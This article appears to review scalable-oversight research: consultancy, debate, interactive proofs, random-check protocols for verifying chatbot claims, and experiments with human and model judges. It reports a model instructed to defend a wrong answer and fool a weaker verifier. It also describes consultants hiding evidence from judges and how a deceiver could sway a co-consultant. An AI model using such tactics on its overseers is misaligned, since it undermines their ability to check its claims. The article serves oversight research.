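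Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that one adviser may be enough to get this result if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the adviser wants. Competition between advisers doesn't generally make up for a lack of sophistication or knowledge, but it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Consultancy lacks the opposing adviser that debate relies on, so the judge has to supply the scepticism and knowledge.

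### What the judge doesn't know

Judges in consultancy know what the consultant wants, because they know which answer it is defending. But they usually don't know what evidence exists, whereas Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

Suppose instead that half of the car sellers never had an inspection, whatever the quality of their cars. A missing certificate may now mean only that the car was never inspected. Sellers of grade 1 and 2 cars withhold their certificates, and buyers can't tell these cars from uninspected ones. Buyers who allow for this pay about £2,170 for a car without a certificate, so the seller of a grade 1 car gets more than twice what it is worth. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds more generally that some information always stays hidden when the seller may have no conclusive evidence.

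When a consultant says that a story never explains a character's motive, a judge who can't see the story doesn't know whether this is true. GPT-4 made this claim truthfully in one of the 2023 sessions, but the judge didn't believe it. Treating every missing explanation as proof of lying would protect judges from dishonest consultants but make them reject many honest ones.

The limit on quotations adds another difficulty. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A judge could reason similarly about a consultant's three best quotations, but would need to know how strong the best three would be if the answer were true.

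Researchers can supply some of this missing knowledge. The judge of *Muck Man* could see from the position numbers on certified quotations that seven words were missing, so a refusal to reveal them would have been incriminating. But certification covers only the words, and a consultant can still misrepresent what a quotation means. Judges also have to act on their suspicions, which some in the 2023 sessions failed to do.

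### Catching a liar with random questions

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, who may be dishonest, tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power. The verifier asks random questions that a prover with a false claim will probably fail. These questions protect the verifier even if it doesn't know what evidence the prover holds.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. One network might be four dots in a row, joined by three lines, and the other a central dot joined to each of three others. These are easy to tell apart, but with 100 dots there are far too many renamings to try them all.

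Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised a protocol for this problem in the 1980s. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, renames its dots at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover must say which network it came from. If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the renamed copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any answer has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in all of 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

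The verifier never learns how to tell the networks apart, but it knows the correct answer to each question because it flipped the coin. Each right answer doubles the odds that the claim is true, because a right answer is certain if the claim is true and has a 50% chance if the claim is false. The over-updating judge, by contrast, raises the odds after an argument that would have been just as strong if the claim were false.

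Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve in any amount of time using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with perfect play covers the same class. So for problems with an exact mathematical description, one untrusted prover can in principle do as much as two debaters.

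### Why ordinary questions carry no such guarantee

In the invented lighthouse session, the judge asked whether anyone else was nearby. The judge didn't know the answer, so the consultant could say no without much risk. Free-form questions don't guarantee even a 1% chance of exposing a false claim.

Shamir's theorem doesn't solve this, because it requires an exact description of every step in the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of checking a long legal contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is correct. Computer scientists treat such a person as an oracle, which gives answers but not the steps behind them. The theorem on debate still holds when a computation uses an oracle, but Shamir's does not. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan later proved that no single-prover method can efficiently cover every computation of this kind. If the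 result depends on 10,000 judgements all being right, a liar needs to falsify only one, so the verifier would have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can be enough when the computation is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong judgements doesn't change the result. Suppose that up to 1% of the 10,000 judgements could be wrong without affecting the verdict on the contract. A liar would have to falsify more than 100 of them, so each random check by the verifier has at least a 1% chance of exposing the lie. After 300 checks, the chance of missing it is below 5%. The full protocols also have to prove that the prover combined the judgements correctly, but the number of human judgements they need still depends on the tolerated share of errors, not on the total number of judgements.

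They suggest that people could make many tasks robust by asking several judges the same question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help when a single sentence in the hidden story settles the question, as the arrival of the brother's boat does in the lighthouse example, because the consultant only needs to hide that sentence.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a paper from September 2026, adapts this approach to a person questioning a chatbot. The person counts only passed checks as evidence, not the chatbot's arguments, and each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim.

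In the paper's example, a chatbot claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as no speaker having overlapping sessions. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the chatbot for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule breaks at least one of the J requirements, each round has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a violation, whatever the chatbot says.

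The person may also make mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

Q = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/Q. A judge who tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a false claim accepts when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The judge rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out first. The risk stays within 5% because the evidence for a false claim doesn't grow on average. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most Q, which multiplies the evidence by 1/Q, and otherwise the evidence drops to zero. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in 20 chance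 of ever reaching £20.

True claims can fail too, because an honest chatbot may cite the wrong record or the person may misread it. If a is the lowest chance that an honest chatbot answers adequately, a true claim passes n checks with a probability of at least (a × c)ⁿ, and this lower bound falls as n rises. A longer review therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

A person can check a matrix product, A × B = C, reliably enough to meet both of the paper's targets. The person chooses a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C has one wrong entry, the error shows whenever the list has a 1 in the matching position, which is half the time. With the paper's assumed reliability of about 99% per check, four checks bring the evidence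 to about 15 and five to about 31. Five checks also accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. A sixth would lower that guarantee below the paper's target of 90%, so five is the only number of checks that meets both targets.

With 100 requirements and a person who performs 90% of checks correctly, the evidence under this schedule reaches 20 only after 332 passes. A true claim would almost certainly fail a check through human error before then, and checking all 100 requirements once would be less work.

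A hidden story has the same problem. An average story from the 2023 experiments divides into 56 pieces of 500 characters. If only one piece contradicts the false answer, a judge who never makes mistakes would need 167 random draws to reach the threshold, but could read the whole story by taking each of the 56 pieces once.

The protocol also needs a claim that is definitely true or false, which excludes matters of taste and contested judgements. The paper offers no way to work out q from a free-form conversation, and nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the checks reliably.

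### Two models without the prescribed checks

The paper's experiments are less strict than its theory. One model, the prover, proposed an answer. Another, the verifier, challenged it and then accepted or rejected it on its own judgement, without a list of checks or an evidence threshold. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), two sets of difficult academic questions. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

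| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

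On GPQA, the verifier, Haiku, accepted Sonnet's correct answers at a rate 52 percentage points higher than its wrong ones, so rewarding Sonnet for each acceptance would have favored correct answers. On HLE, the same two models showed no such gap. The paper suggests that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check such hard claims, and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

In another test, Sonnet knew the correct GPQA answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one. It fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 sessions, and in 18 when the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Overall, Sonnet fooled Haiku in 8% of these sessions, compared with 15% when it defended its own mistakes. With only 47 such mistakes, the gap could be chance, but judges also did worse with the consultant's own mistakes in the 2024 experiments by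 Kenton and colleagues.

### Simple help for people with a usually reliable adviser

Most people who consult a chatbot have no list of checks, only a sense that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues found that such people did no better overall when they read a case for each answer or did guided online research than with open consultancy alone.

In the first study, each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability before and after talking to the model, and spent about seven minutes per question. (The paper names GPT-4 when introducing the study, but its methods section lists GPT-3.5 as the model used.) Some participants knew they could win a £6 bonus if their way of questioning improved an AI's accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

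| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| After talking to the model | 69% |
| After reading both cases and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model answering alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped, but participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answer. The four-point gap between those who had read both cases and those who hadn't could be chance, but reading them made people defer to the model less. On average, participants who had read both cases multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 2.9, and the others by about 5 (converted from the paper's log-odds). For an adviser known to be right three times in four, the correct factor is 3. But participants didn't know the model's accuracy, and the group that deferred more had slightly better Brier scores, probably because the model was usually right.

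Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had got it wrong when asked beforehand. In 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, combined information from several of its replies, or both. The researchers caution that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

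In the second study, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them received guidance, a list of research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of participants, the list seemed to make people slightly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so poor guidance may explain the result.

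Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, these results don't show that the answers did harm. But they also give no sign that reading answers from an adviser who was right 75% of the time added anything to 20 minutes of independent research.

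### Two consultants who can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a protocol that leaves less work for the judge. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on. In each of up to five turns, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

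The protocol assumes that both consultants follow their instructions and reason in good faith. The paper acknowledges that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine both the protocol and debate. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges on 620 difficult academic questions where exactly one consultant was right at the start.

| Consultants | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger consultant alone |
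|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline here. Choosing between the consultants' first answers by coin flip would have scored 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better after reading two independent cases than after reading the discussion. On average, always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have beaten every protocol, but the judge would have needed to know which consultant was stronger.

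The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed little, because the consultants agreed on at least 96% of questions and it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the errors must therefore have come from what the paper calls agreement traps, where both consultants choose the same wrong answer. A consultant trying to deceive this judge would only need to persuade the other consultant.

### What each remedy demands

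| Remedy | What the judge needs | What the judge can assume about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as bad news | Knowledge of what evidence should exist, and willingness to punish gaps | It may hide evidence but can't forge it |
| Interactive proof | A precisely defined claim, and secret random choices in some protocols | Nothing |
| Random checks by a person | A complete list of requirements, reliable records and enough time | Nothing, but an honest adviser must answer well enough for true claims to pass |
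| Reading a case for each answer | Ability to compare the two | It argues about equally well for both |
| Online research | Time, good sources and resistance to confirmation bias | It is usually right |
| Disagreement resolution | Very little | Both advisers reason honestly |

A judge can use the remedies that withstand a determined liar only if it knows a lot about the structure of the claim. The remedies that work on almost any question require an adviser that is mostly honest or at least makes detectable mistakes. With a critic, the judge needs to know less about where to look but has to check the critic's objections.

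When the judge can't see the story, experimenters could give it some of the knowledge that Milgrom's buyer has. A weaker model that the judge trusts could list the scenes in order, without trying to answer the question. The judge of the spy story would then have seen an entry for the stolen car at the hospital and could have asked for that passage, instead of requesting the first and last 500 characters. A consultant who refused would have revealed that it was hiding something. The list alone might reveal the answer to easier questions, so an experiment would have to compare judges who have only the list with judges who also have a consultant.
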